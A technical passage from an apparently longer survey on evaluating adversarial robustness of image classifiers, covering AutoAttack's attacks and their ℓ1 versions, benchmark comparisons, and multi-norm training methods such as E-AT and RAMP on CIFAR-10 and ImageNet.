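Many of the inflated ℓ1 figures came from attacks that were too weak for the model or had unsuitable settings. AutoAttack uses a fixed set of attacks with preset settings, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose them. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack with four attacks for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Croce and Hein added an ℓ1 version in 2021.

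AutoAttack was first tested on 49 models whose authors had published robust accuracies, and it gave a lower figure for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. For the other model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points above the published one, which came from a test that used much more computation, with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

### The four attacks

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, or APGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, which the evaluator has to guess. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and halves it when progress stalls. In a 100-step run, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last check and the best loss has not improved since.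 After each halving, the search resumes from the best image so far.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD that differed in step size and momentum on 43 ℓ∞ models. With the same loss and number of steps, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the models where it lost had masked gradients, and an extreme fixed step size worked best on those.

The first APGD attack raises the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, which is −log p for a true label with probability p. The gradient of this loss can round to exactly zero, whatever the step size. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by 10 never changes the predicted class, but it can make the gradient vanish by pushing the top probability very close to 1. An ℓ∞ step uses only the sign of each gradient component, so tiny components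 would do no harm, but a component of zero gives no direction.

The second APGD attack therefore uses the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR. Write s_y for the logit of the true class y, r for the highest logit of any wrong class, and s₍₁₎, s₍₂₎, s₍₃₎, … for all the logits sorted from highest to lowest. Then

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - s_y}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}$$

Suppose an image of a cat has logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog, 1 for deer and 0 for frog. The DLR loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 10, or adding 7 to each, leaves the loss at −0.5, so rescaling the logits can't make the gradient vanish. The loss becomes positive only when the model misclassifies the image.

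AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at one wrong class t at a time:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{s_t - s_y}{s_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{(3)} + s_{(4)}\right)}$$

The targeted DLR loss needs a different denominator because, with the original one, the loss would equal −1 for every correctly classified image when the target class ranks third, leaving the attack no gradient to follow. The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. Any misclassification counts as a success, even if it isn't the target class. The targeted attack beat the untargeted DLR attack in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, once by 12.5 points.

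The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack looks for the smallest change that fools the model, instead of raising the loss within a fixed ball. It treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as locally flat and uses the gradients of the logits to find the nearest point across it. The evaluator then compares the size of the change with the budget. AutoAttack uses the targeted form here too, because the untargeted form needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

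Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square patch of the image and keeps the change if the true class's lead over the best wrong class shrinks. The patches get smaller as the search goes on.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of five ℓ∞ models from the 2020 test under each attack alone. Each model is named after the first author of its defence. The first four are for CIFAR-10 and the last is for MNIST.

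| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.7 | 61.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 59.5 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Chan | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Jang (MNIST) | 98.5 | 94.1 | 93.6 | 94.7 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

Carmon's model is typical of good adversarial training, with accuracies under the three gradient-based attacks within about 2 percentage points of one another. Atzmon's model has the logit-scale problem, and the cross-entropy attack barely lowers its accuracy. FAB doesn't lower the accuracy of Xiao's model at all. Square Attack is the strongest attack on Jang's model, as it was on all nine MNIST models in the test.

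APGD on the targeted DLR loss was the most reliable attack. Across all 49 models, accuracy under it was never more than 12 points higher than under the best single attack. The largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD on cross-entropy.

### ℓ1-APGD, step by step

APGD could not simply switch to ℓ1, because the steepest ℓ1 step is nearly useless. If wᵢ is the slope of the loss at value i, a small change δ raises the loss by about Σwᵢδᵢ, and

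$$\sum_i w_i\delta_i \;\le\; \max_i |w_i| \cdot \sum_i |\delta_i|$$

The two sides are equal when the whole budget goes to the single value with the steepest slope. The box constraint spreads the best step over more values, and Croce and Hein calculate an average of about 24.7 at ε = 12. This average is the expected number of random distances between 0 and 1 needed to use up ε, which is very nearly 2ε + 2/3 when the distances are uniformly distributed.

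Steps of about 25 values would still be slow, since an attack has only 100 or so iterations and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values. ℓ1-APGD therefore begins with dense steps and makes them sparser as it learns which values matter:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image and select the share k of values with the steepest slopes. At first k is 0.2, or 614 values on CIFAR-10.
2. Move each selected value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. The amounts add up to the step size η, which starts at ε. With ε = 12, each value moves by about 0.02.
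3. Project exactly onto the part of the ℓ1 ball that lies inside the box. Store the image if its loss is the highest so far.
4. After every 4% of the iterations, count the values in which the stored image differs from the original. The next steps will change that number divided by 1.5.
5. At the same checkpoint, reset η. If k has fallen by more than 5%, set η back to ε and continue from the stored image. If not, divide η by 1.5, but never let it drop below ε/10.

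Suppose the stored image differs from the original in 600 values at the first checkpoint. The next steps change 400 values. Because this is far fewer than 614, η stays at 12, and each value now moves by 0.03. If the stored image stops getting sparser, η shrinks at successive checkpoints from 12 to 8, 5.3, 3.6, 2.4, 1.6 and 1.2.

ℓ1-APGD returns to large steps because sparser steps reach parts of the ball that denser ones could not. In the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions, by contrast, the step size only shrinks. No rule makes ℓ1-APGD change 2ε values per step, but Croce and Hein found that the average number towards the end of a run was of that order.

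The version in AutoAttack adds a three-phase search. It spends 30% of its iterations in a ball of radius 3ε, 30% in one of radius 2ε and the last 40% in the ball of radius ε, each intersected with the box. After each of the first two phases, it projects the result onto the next ball and continues from there. The images with the highest loss probably lie on thin edges and corners of the ball of radius ε, which take many steps to find. In the larger balls, the same images are interior points and much easier to approach. A 100-step run makes only 40 steps inside the allowed set, but in Croce and Hein's comparison it still did better than 100 steps at radius ε.

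### Square Attack under ℓ1

Square Attack had no ℓ1 version, so Croce and Hein adapted the ℓ2 one. At each step it picks two square windows in the image, removes the changes made so far in one, and uses the freed budget in the other, along with a share of any unused budget. The ℓ2 version clips the result to the box of valid pixel values, which worked badly for ℓ1. The ℓ1 version instead multiplies all the changes by 3 and then projects exactly onto the part of the ℓ1 ball that lies inside the box.

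Multiplying by 3 makes the changes sparser. Large changes reach the limits of the box, and the projection shrinks the rest by equal amounts, which sets many of the small ones to zero. The resulting attack beat both earlier gradient-free ℓ1 attacks on all twelve models tested. On the AVG model of Maini and colleagues, it reduced accuracy to 68.4%, compared with 77.4% for the Pointwise attack and 81.3% for ZO-ADMM.

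### Twelve models, five ways to attack them

Croce and Hein compared ℓ1-AutoAttack with SLIDE, EAD, ALMA and B&B on twelve CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 test images and an ℓ1 budget of 12. EAD, ALMA and B&B search for the smallest ℓ1 change that makes the model misclassify an image. SLIDE and B&B ran with 10 restarts of 100 iterations each, ALMA ran for 1,000 iterations, and EAD ran for 9,000 because it repeats its search for nine penalty settings. The table gives accuracies in percent.

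| Model | EAD | ALMA | SLIDE | B&B | ℓ1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein, trained on ℓ1-APGD | 63.3 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| Madaan and colleagues, several norms | 54.5 | 54.3 | 55.1 | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| AVG, Maini and colleagues | 50.0 | 49.7 | 52.3 | 49.0 | 46.8 |
| MSD, Maini and colleagues | 50.1 | 49.8 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 46.5 |
| Augustin and colleagues, ℓ2 | 46.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
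| Engstrom and colleagues, ℓ2 | 36.4 | 34.7 | 30.6 | 27.5 | 26.9 |
| Rice and colleagues, ℓ2 | 33.9 | 32.4 | 28.1 | 24.2 | 24.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues, ℓ∞ | 34.4 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 59.3 | 16.9 |
| Kim and colleagues, ℓ∞, retrained | 24.4 | 22.9 | 19.9 | 15.7 | 15.1 |
| Carmon and colleagues, ℓ∞ | 26.2 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| Xu and Yang, ℓ∞ | 18.1 | 14.5 | 13.9 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ℓ∞ | 12.5 | 10.0 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 4.9 |

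AutoAttack gives the lowest robust accuracy for ten models and ties with B&B on the model by Madaan and colleagues. B&B's result is 0.4 points lower on the model that Croce and Hein trained with ℓ1-APGD. B&B comes closest to AutoAttack on most models but is also the slowest attack. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 iterations took 149 seconds with B&B and 27 seconds with ℓ1-APGD. On ImageNet, the times were 3,612 and 254 seconds.

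Because AutoAttack is an ensemble, it is fairer to compare it with another ensemble, such as the five older attacks combined (these four and the Pointwise attack). With less than half the computation, AutoAttack was stronger than this combination on seven models, tied on one, and weaker on four by 0.1 to 0.7 points. The robust accuracy it reports is therefore still an upper bound, but for ordinary models it is a good one, with an error of perhaps half a point.

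The results on the model by Xiao and colleagues show why the ensemble should include a gradient-free attack. Each layer of this network keeps only the largest signals and sets the rest to zero, so its gradients mislead attackers. Its clean accuracy is 79.4%. FAB left it at 78.6% and ALMA at 75.0%, so an evaluator using only those two would have ranked the model the most ℓ1-robust of the twelve. A single 100-iteration run of B&B left accuracy at 72.6%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.2% by itself. The full ensemble reduced it to 16.9%, because the APGD attacks broke some images that Square Attack had missed.

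Combining attacks also helps on models that do not mask their gradients. On the ℓ2-trained model by Augustin and colleagues, APGD reduced accuracy to 34.7% with the cross-entropy loss and to 34.5% with the targeted DLR loss. Together they reduced it to 31.1%, because each succeeded on some images where the other failed.

### A run over three norms

A full test of a model under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ uses one ensemble of attacks per norm. The table lists the maximum computation each ensemble can use per image.

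| Attack | ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | 5 runs of 100 iterations |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | 5 runs of 100 iterations |
| FAB, targeted | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 queries |

For each norm, the test starts with the correctly classified images and runs the attacks in the order of the table. Each attack receives only the images that all earlier ones failed to break, as Croce and colleagues describe for RobustBench. The three runs produce the three columns of flags that the union score combines.

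Robust images take the most computation because every attack runs on them to the end. An APGD iteration takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so APGD's 1,000 iterations take 2,000 passes. FAB takes about 2,250 and Square Attack up to 5,000. The total is more than 9,000 passes per robust image for each norm, over half of them for Square Attack. The averages that Scionis and colleagues measured imply a slightly higher total, just under 10,000.

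They also recorded how many passes AutoAttack used on a CIFAR-10 model that Maini and colleagues had trained on all three norms. The average per image was 3,587 under ℓ∞, 4,195 under ℓ1 and 5,807 under ℓ2, or 13,589 in total. AutoAttack used the most passes under ℓ2 because the model was most robust there.

An evaluator who wants only the union score can start with the norm under which the model is least robust, then run the other attacks only on the images that survive. Here, 35.5% of the images survived the ℓ∞ attacks. Running the other two ensembles on only those images would cut the total by at least a fifth, to at most about 10,600 passes. However, this would not give the separate ℓ1 and ℓ2 accuracies, which most papers report.

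### Running only the two APGD attacks

Many union scores come from a shorter test. In their 2022 work on E-AT, Croce and Hein used only the two APGD attacks for each norm, with the same settings as in AutoAttack. They did so because earlier results had shown that these two attacks are already accurate on adversarially trained models, and because their networks were very large and had to be tested three times. The shorter test reduces the number of passes for a robust image from nearly 30,000 to about 6,000.

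Results on the twelve ℓ1 models support the first reason. For eleven of them, the two APGD attacks gave a robust accuracy within 0.3 points of the full ensemble's. The exception was again the model by Xiao and colleagues, for which the two attacks gave 27.2% and the full ensemble 16.9%. So the shortcut works for the models it was meant for but overestimates the robustness of a model with masked gradients. An evaluator often can't tell in advance whether a new model masks gradients, especially if its training method is new, and the shortcut removes the check that would reveal this.

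MNIST models need more caution, even when adversarially trained. On the ℓ∞ network of Mądry and colleagues, each APGD attack alone left 90.6% accuracy, while the full ensemble left 88.5%. On Jang's model, in the first table of this section, the stronger of the two APGD attacks left 93.6% and the full ensemble 88.0%. Threshold filters of the kind Tramèr and Boneh found are a plausible cause of these gaps. Running the two APGD attacks together would close some of them, but it is safer to include Square Attack in any union test on MNIST.

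### When the score is unreliable

RobustBench accepts only models that a fixed set of attacks can evaluate reliably, so Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence. Networks whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, for example because they round their inputs, provide no useful information to gradient-based attacks. Networks that run an optimization loop for every prediction make gradients very difficult or slow to compute. Randomized networks may give different answers for the same image, which changes the definition of robust accuracy.

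AutoAttack has a version for randomized models. It averages the gradient over 20 passes at each APGD step, and Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 passes. It leaves out FAB because FAB's adversarial images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness makes them fail. Croce and Hein ran this version in nine tests of randomized defences and measured lower accuracy than published in all nine, by more than 10 points in seven. One defence's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 9.9%. RobustBench still excludes randomized models, because averaging gradients is sometimes not enough and the true accuracy could be even lower.

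AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness when a model was trained on one of its attacks, and this problem is harder to notice. The ℓ1 model that Croce and Hein trained on ℓ1-APGD had 0.6 points higher robust accuracy under ℓ1-AutoAttack than under the five older attacks. Adding FAB and Square Attack to the two APGD attacks didn't change the figure.

The same problem could bias comparisons between training methods. In the E-AT experiments, Croce and Hein trained SAT and E-AT on APGD, but AVG, MAX and MSD on older versions of PGD, and then tested all five with APGD alone. Any overfitting to APGD would favour SAT and E-AT. Correcting for it would therefore widen SAT's 3.6-point deficit to MAX in union accuracy. But even an effect as small as the one in the ℓ1 model would matter when two methods are within a point of each other.

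For the harder cases, researchers write adaptive attacks, each designed for one particular defence after studying how it works. If a layer has no useful gradient, for example, the attacker can run the real layer forwards and use a smooth approximation of it when computing gradients. For a network with an optimization loop, the attacker usually combines several custom losses. This work is laborious and depends on the attacker's skill. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and others broke several defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

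RobustBench combines the two approaches by using AutoAttack for the standard score and listing the lowest accuracy anyone has found in a separate column. AutoAttack also raises a warning if it detects signs that its score is unreliable. For strong adversarially trained models, the extra attacks hardly change the measured accuracy. In the 2021 paper, the two columns differed by 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points for the top three CIFAR-10 entries. These small differences don't show that AutoAttack's score is reliable for a defence that works in an unusual way.

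### Is this still the best set of attacks?

AutoAttack's components date from 2020 and 2021, and newer work has compared them with other attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., AAAI 2025) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks in 815 experiments, allowing each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It compared each attack's curve of accuracy against perturbation budget with the attack frontier, the curve that all the attacks produce together. An attack's optimality score is 100% if its curve matches the frontier and falls as the area between the two grows.

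APGD or its targeted version came first, or tied for first, on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and on ImageNet under ℓ1 and ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, the best attack was PDPGD, which is not part of AutoAttack. It scored 93.2% to APGD's 90.9% and was about three times as fast. FAB did not make the top five under any norm. No attack reached 100%, which is an argument for combining several.

Scores in the test also depended heavily on the implementation. The original ℓ1-APGD scored 90.9%, but the version in a popular library, ART, scored 26%. ART starts the attack five times by default instead of once, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the original ℓ∞ APGD scored 39.1% with cross-entropy, while a version in another library that uses the DLR loss scored 97%. A report of APGD results is therefore incomplete without the implementation and the loss, which can affect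 the score more than the choice of attack.

Scionis and colleagues' minimum-norm ensembles include a new version of APGD that adjusts its radius for each image as it runs. Their algorithm starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds passes for whichever attack brings the greatest improvement per pass. They built the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. The smallest ℓ1 ensemble uses 4,000 passes per image: 2,900 for the new APGD with its two losses, 800 for PDPGD and 300 for FMN.

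The table compares their largest ensembles, with 12,000 passes, with AutoAttack on the 13 new models at a single budget per norm.

| Norm | Models where the new ensemble is at least as strong | Average accuracy relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The ℓ2 gap comes mostly from ImageNet models tested at a budget of 3. Three of them had about 4 to 5 points lower accuracy under the new ensemble than under AutoAttack, and one had 15.5% instead of 20.3%. On the CIFAR-10 models, the gap was at most 1.5 points. AutoAttack therefore overstates ℓ2 robustness on some ImageNet models, and published ℓ2 robust accuracies for ImageNet may be too high.

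The effect on union accuracy is probably smaller, because ℓ2 is rarely the weakest norm. For the CIFAR-10 model that Maini and colleagues trained on all three norms, robust accuracy under ℓ1 was 40.3% with the new ensemble and 41.3% with AutoAttack. Under ℓ2 it was 58.9% with both, and under ℓ∞ it was 36.0% with the new ensemble and 35.5% with AutoAttack. The weakest norm is ℓ∞, where AutoAttack is slightly stronger, so switching ensembles would barely change union accuracy. This model was one of the 17 used to build the new ensembles, which if anything should favour them.

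The new ensembles mainly help by letting evaluators choose how much computation to use. AutoAttack's computation depends on how many images survive, while the new ensembles use a fixed 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes, and each larger ensemble extends the smaller one. More passes can only shorten the distances and lower the curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new model without running the rest.

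The ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't faithfully test models with masked gradients. For example, they lack Square Attack, which was the most effective attack against the network by Xiao and colleagues. Until someone adds a gradient-free attack to the pool, which the method allows, evaluators who use these ensembles should also run Square Attack.

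## What accuracies have been reported on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet?

In 2024, Jiang and Singh reported union accuracies of 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, which they described as the state of the art. Newer models may well score higher. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 also give multi-norm scores, but they use other budgets, datasets or definitions, so their numbers are not directly comparable with these.

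The table gives one CIFAR-10 result from each of five papers, in order of date, with budgets listed in the order ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1. For one of these papers, *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021), Patil, Tuttle and colleagues trained only on ℓ∞ attacks and added random noise to the input.

| Year | Source and method | Network | Budgets | Extra data | Attacks | Test images | Union (%) |
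|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Tramèr and Boneh, MAX | wide ResNet | 4/255, none, 7.84 | no | PGD, SLIDE, EAD, gradient-free | 1,000 | 61.1 |
| 2020 | Maini and colleagues, MSD | PreAct ResNet-18 | 0.03, 0.5, 12 | no | PGD and gradient-free | 1,000 | 47.0 |
| 2021 | Patil and colleagues, SNAP | ResNet-18 | 0.031, 0.5, 12 | no | PGD | 1,000 | 41.2 |
| 2022 | Croce and Hein, E-AT | WideResNet-70-16 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | yes | two APGD attacks | 1,000 | 51.2 |
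| 2024 | Jiang and Singh, RAMP | WideResNet-70-16 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | yes | AutoAttack | 10,000 | 53.3 |

### CIFAR-10 from 2019 to 2021

Tramèr and Boneh's 61.1% is the highest figure in the table, but it comes from the easiest test. Their ℓ∞ budget is half the standard one, their ℓ1 budget is about two thirds of the standard one, and they ran no ℓ2 attacks. Even a model trained only on ℓ1 attacks had 53.1% union accuracy in this test, so training on both norms added 8 points. At the standard budgets, Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 trained only on ℓ1 attacks had 22.1%, and their MAX model had 44.0%. A high union score at small budgets is therefore weaker evidence that a model is robust to several norms.

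Maini and colleagues reported the first prominent result at nearly standard budgets, 47.0% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 with MSD training. Patil and colleagues retrained MSD from the released code and also measured 47.0%, using similar attacks. The stronger APGD attacks reduced the released model's accuracy to 41.4%, at a slightly larger ℓ∞ budget. The replication did not reveal the overestimate because its attacks had the same weakness.

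In the retraining, MSD's union accuracy also depended heavily on the number of attack steps used in training. It was 47.0% with 50 steps, 37.3% with 20, 33.3% with 10 and 12.6% with 5. The 50-step run took 1,693 minutes on one graphics processor, about five times as long as the 10-step run. Yet Croce and Hein trained MSD with 10 steps and reached 43.9% under stronger attacks. They trained for 80 epochs instead of 50 and kept the best version of the network from the run, so having fewer steps was probably not the only reason the shorter runs scored lower.

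Patil and colleagues designed SNAP (shaped noise augmented processing) to avoid the computation needed to attack under every norm. SNAP puts a layer in front of the network that adds random noise to each input value. The network trains on ordinary ℓ∞ attacks. Every ten epochs, SNAP redistributes a fixed total amount of noise so that the values an ℓ2 attack changes most receive more. The final prediction is an average over several noise samples.

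PGD training against ℓ∞ alone gave 15.0% union accuracy, and adding noise raised this to 26.6% (uniform), 31.9% (Gaussian) or 35.6% (Laplace). Laplace noise has the most extreme values of the three, which makes it most like an ℓ1 change. Most of its gain was in ℓ1 accuracy, which rose from 15.0% to 40.1%. The best result, 41.2%, combined SNAP with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Training took 566 minutes, a third of the time for 50-step MSD.

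The 41.2% accuracy is probably too high. It was measured using PGD with 100 steps and 10 restarts, the kind of test that overstated MSD's accuracy by several points. Random noise also makes a model harder to attack reliably. Patil and colleagues averaged over 8 noise samples before computing each gradient, while AutoAttack's version for randomized models averages over 20.

### Fine-tuning a large network

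By 2022, the most ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 networks were so large that training them from scratch on several norms was very slow. Croce and Hein instead fine-tuned networks that already resisted one norm, using E-AT for three epochs. They started from a WideResNet-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues had trained on ℓ∞ attacks with extra data, and fine-tuned it with 500,000 extra images from Carmon and colleagues.

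| WideResNet-70-16, accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| After three epochs of E-AT | 54.3 | 78.2 | 58.3 | 51.2 |

Fine-tuning raised the network's robust accuracy by 50.2 points under ℓ1 and 11.3 under ℓ2, but lowered it by 11.3 under ℓ∞, which became its weakest norm. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 90.7% before fine-tuning to the 89.6% that Jiang and Singh measured in a later repeat of the experiment.

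E-AT gains ℓ1 robustness this quickly partly because of how it chooses attacks. It keeps a running error rate for ℓ1-attacked batches, e₁, and one for ℓ∞-attacked batches, e∞, and picks the attack for the next batch with probability

$$P(\ell_1)=\frac{e_1}{e_1+e_\infty}, \qquad P(\ell_\infty)=\frac{e_\infty}{e_1+e_\infty}$$

If the network fails on 90% of ℓ1-attacked images and 30% of ℓ∞-attacked ones, three-quarters of the batches use ℓ1 attacks. That share falls as the network becomes more robust to ℓ1 attacks.

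Union accuracy also depended on the starting network. Three epochs of E-AT gave 42.2% when the ResNet-18 had first been trained for ℓ∞ robustness, 40.3% when it had been trained for ℓ1, and 39.4% for ℓ2. Croce and Hein attribute this to ℓ∞ being the hardest norm at these budgets, so it helps to start with robustness to it. A ResNet-18 with no robustness training reached only 29.8%, and its clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 66.6%.

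Running E-AT for more than three epochs can improve accuracy slightly. In a run with the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18, union accuracy rose from 41.2% after three epochs to 43.2% after fifteen, and clean accuracy also rose. On the WideResNet-70-16, one epoch with the extra data takes more than 10,000 seconds, so three epochs take over eight hours. Eighty epochs, the length of the ResNet-18 runs, would take more than nine days.

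The extra data probably helped more than the size of the network. A WideResNet-34-20 without extra data reached 46.2%, a WideResNet-28-10 with extra data 50.1%, and the much larger WideResNet-70-16 with extra data 51.2%. These scores come from 1,000 images each, so the difference between the last two could be chance. Jiang and Singh repeated the test on all 10,000 test images and found nearly the same pattern, with scores of 45.1%, 50.5% and 51.6%. An epoch of E-AT took five times as long on the largest network as on the WideResNet-28-10, and accuracy was only about one point higher.

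### RAMP's 53.3%

Jiang and Singh noticed that a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks loses much of its ℓ∞ robustness after a single epoch of training on ℓ1 attacks. RAMP tries to prevent this. For each image, it makes one version with an ℓ∞ attack and one with an ℓ1 attack, and its loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\max} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The first part is the ordinary training loss on whichever version is worse for the model, as in MAX. The second part penalizes the difference between the model's class probabilities for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ versions, using only images that the model classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack. The weight λ was 0.5 for fine-tuning. RAMP's other component, which mixes in ordinary training, applies only when training from scratch.

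The effect on the WideResNet-70-16 is unusual. Jiang and Singh obtained all figures in the table from their own runs, using AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images.

| Accuracy (%) | E-AT | RAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| ℓ∞ | 54.4 | 54.7 |
| ℓ2 | 76.7 | 74.6 |
| ℓ1 | 58.0 | 57.9 |
| Union | 51.6 | 53.3 |

RAMP has almost the same ℓ∞ and ℓ1 accuracy as E-AT and lower ℓ2 accuracy, but its union accuracy is 1.7 points higher because the sets of images it classifies correctly under each norm overlap more. E-AT classifies 2.8% of the images correctly under the ℓ∞ attacks but fails on them under another norm, compared with 1.4% for RAMP. The second part of the loss should have this effect, since it rewards the network for giving the same answer to both versions of an image. The lead is larger than the sampling error, even if the two scores are treated as independent (±1.4 points),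 but each figure comes from a single training run.

The CIFAR-10 results don't support Jiang and Singh's claim that RAMP helps more as models grow. The gain over E-AT was 1.7 points on both a ResNet-50 and the WideResNet-70-16. The largest gain, 4.8 points, was on a WideResNet-28-10 trained by Carmon and colleagues. That figure is uncertain because the table lists the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies, 55.9% and 74.7%, for RAMP on this network and on Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10, although the two networks differ by 2.6 points in ℓ∞ accuracy under E-AT. The match may be a coincidence or an error in the table.

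The evidence for RAMP is weaker when networks are trained from scratch. With λ = 5, RAMP reached 44.6% on a ResNet-18 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6, while MAX had 44.0% in Croce and Hein's tests. With λ = 2, the setting Jiang and Singh chose for their main experiments, RAMP only ties with MAX, although its clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher. The comparison is unfavorable to RAMP because Jiang and Singh kept the last network from each run and tested it with the full AutoAttack, whereas Croce and Hein kept the best network and used only AutoAttack's two APGD attacks.

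On a WideResNet-28-10 trained without extra data, RAMP reached 45.8%, below the 47.4% for MAX, 46.9% for MSD and 46.4% for E-AT in Croce and Hein's tests. RAMP did beat E-AT in Jiang and Singh's comparison, where their own version of E-AT reached only 44.0%. The 2.4-point gap between the two E-AT results is larger than RAMP's 1.8-point lead in that comparison.

RAMP takes about twice as long as E-AT and 30% less time than MAX. On the WideResNet-70-16, an epoch took 7,258 seconds with RAMP, 3,486 with E-AT and 10,330 with MAX.

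### The first ImageNet figures

Both Patil and colleagues and Croce and Hein present their ImageNet results as the first for a union of norms. Patil and colleagues' paper dates from May 2021 and Croce and Hein's appeared at a conference in 2022, but researchers often circulate papers long before the conference, so Croce and Hein may have had their figures first.

The two sets of results are not comparable because their ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets differ. Patil and colleagues used budgets of 2/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 72 for ℓ1, while Croce and Hein used 4/255, 2 and 255.

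| Patil and colleagues, accuracy (%) | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | 61.7 | 47.8 | 19.9 | 14.8 | 12.6 |
| ResNet-50, with SNAP | 66.8 | 46.1 | 37.8 | 37.4 | 32.4 |
| ResNet-101, ℓ∞ training | 65.4 | 51.8 | 22.8 | 18.8 | 16.1 |
| ResNet-101, with SNAP | 69.7 | 50.3 | 41.1 | 40.2 | 35.4 |

SNAP added about 20 points of union accuracy to each network and improved clean accuracy by 4 to 5 points, with about 5% more training time. The evaluation covered the entire test set but used 100-step PGD. Such attacks overstated ℓ1 accuracy on CIFAR-10 by several points, and SNAP's random noise makes it harder to test than the CIFAR-10 models were, so the ℓ1 and union columns are probably too high. The improvement over ℓ∞ training is large enough that some of it is almost certainly real.

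Croce and Hein fine-tuned five ImageNet networks with E-AT for a single epoch, which took about 13.5 hours. The table gives accuracies before and after fine-tuning. They tested with the two APGD attacks and did not state how many images they used.

| Starting network | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞, Engstrom and colleagues | 62.9 → 58.0 | 29.8 → 27.3 | 17.7 → 41.1 | 0.0 → 24.0 | 0.0 → 21.7 |
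| ResNet-50, ℓ∞, Bai and colleagues | 68.2 → 60.1 | 36.7 → 29.2 | 15.6 → 42.1 | 0.0 → 24.5 | 0.0 → 22.6 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2, Engstrom and colleagues | 58.7 → 56.7 | 25.0 → 26.7 | 40.5 → 41.0 | 14.0 → 25.4 | 13.5 → 23.1 |
| DeiT-S, ℓ∞, Bai and colleagues | 66.4 → 62.6 | 35.6 → 32.2 | 40.1 → 46.1 | 3.1 → 24.8 | 3.1 → 23.6 |
| XCiT-S, ℓ∞, Debenedetti | 72.8 → 68.0 | 41.7 → 36.4 | 45.3 → 51.3 | 2.7 → 28.4 | 2.7 → 26.7 |

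DeiT-S and XCiT-S are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. XCiT-S had the best result, 26.7%, but it also started with the highest clean and ℓ∞ accuracy. Among the ResNet-50s, the network trained on ℓ2 attacks was the best starting point because it already had some ℓ1 robustness. Two more epochs raised its union accuracy only from 23.1% to 23.7%.

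Jiang and Singh repeated E-AT on two of these networks and compared it with RAMP, using AutoAttack on all test images.

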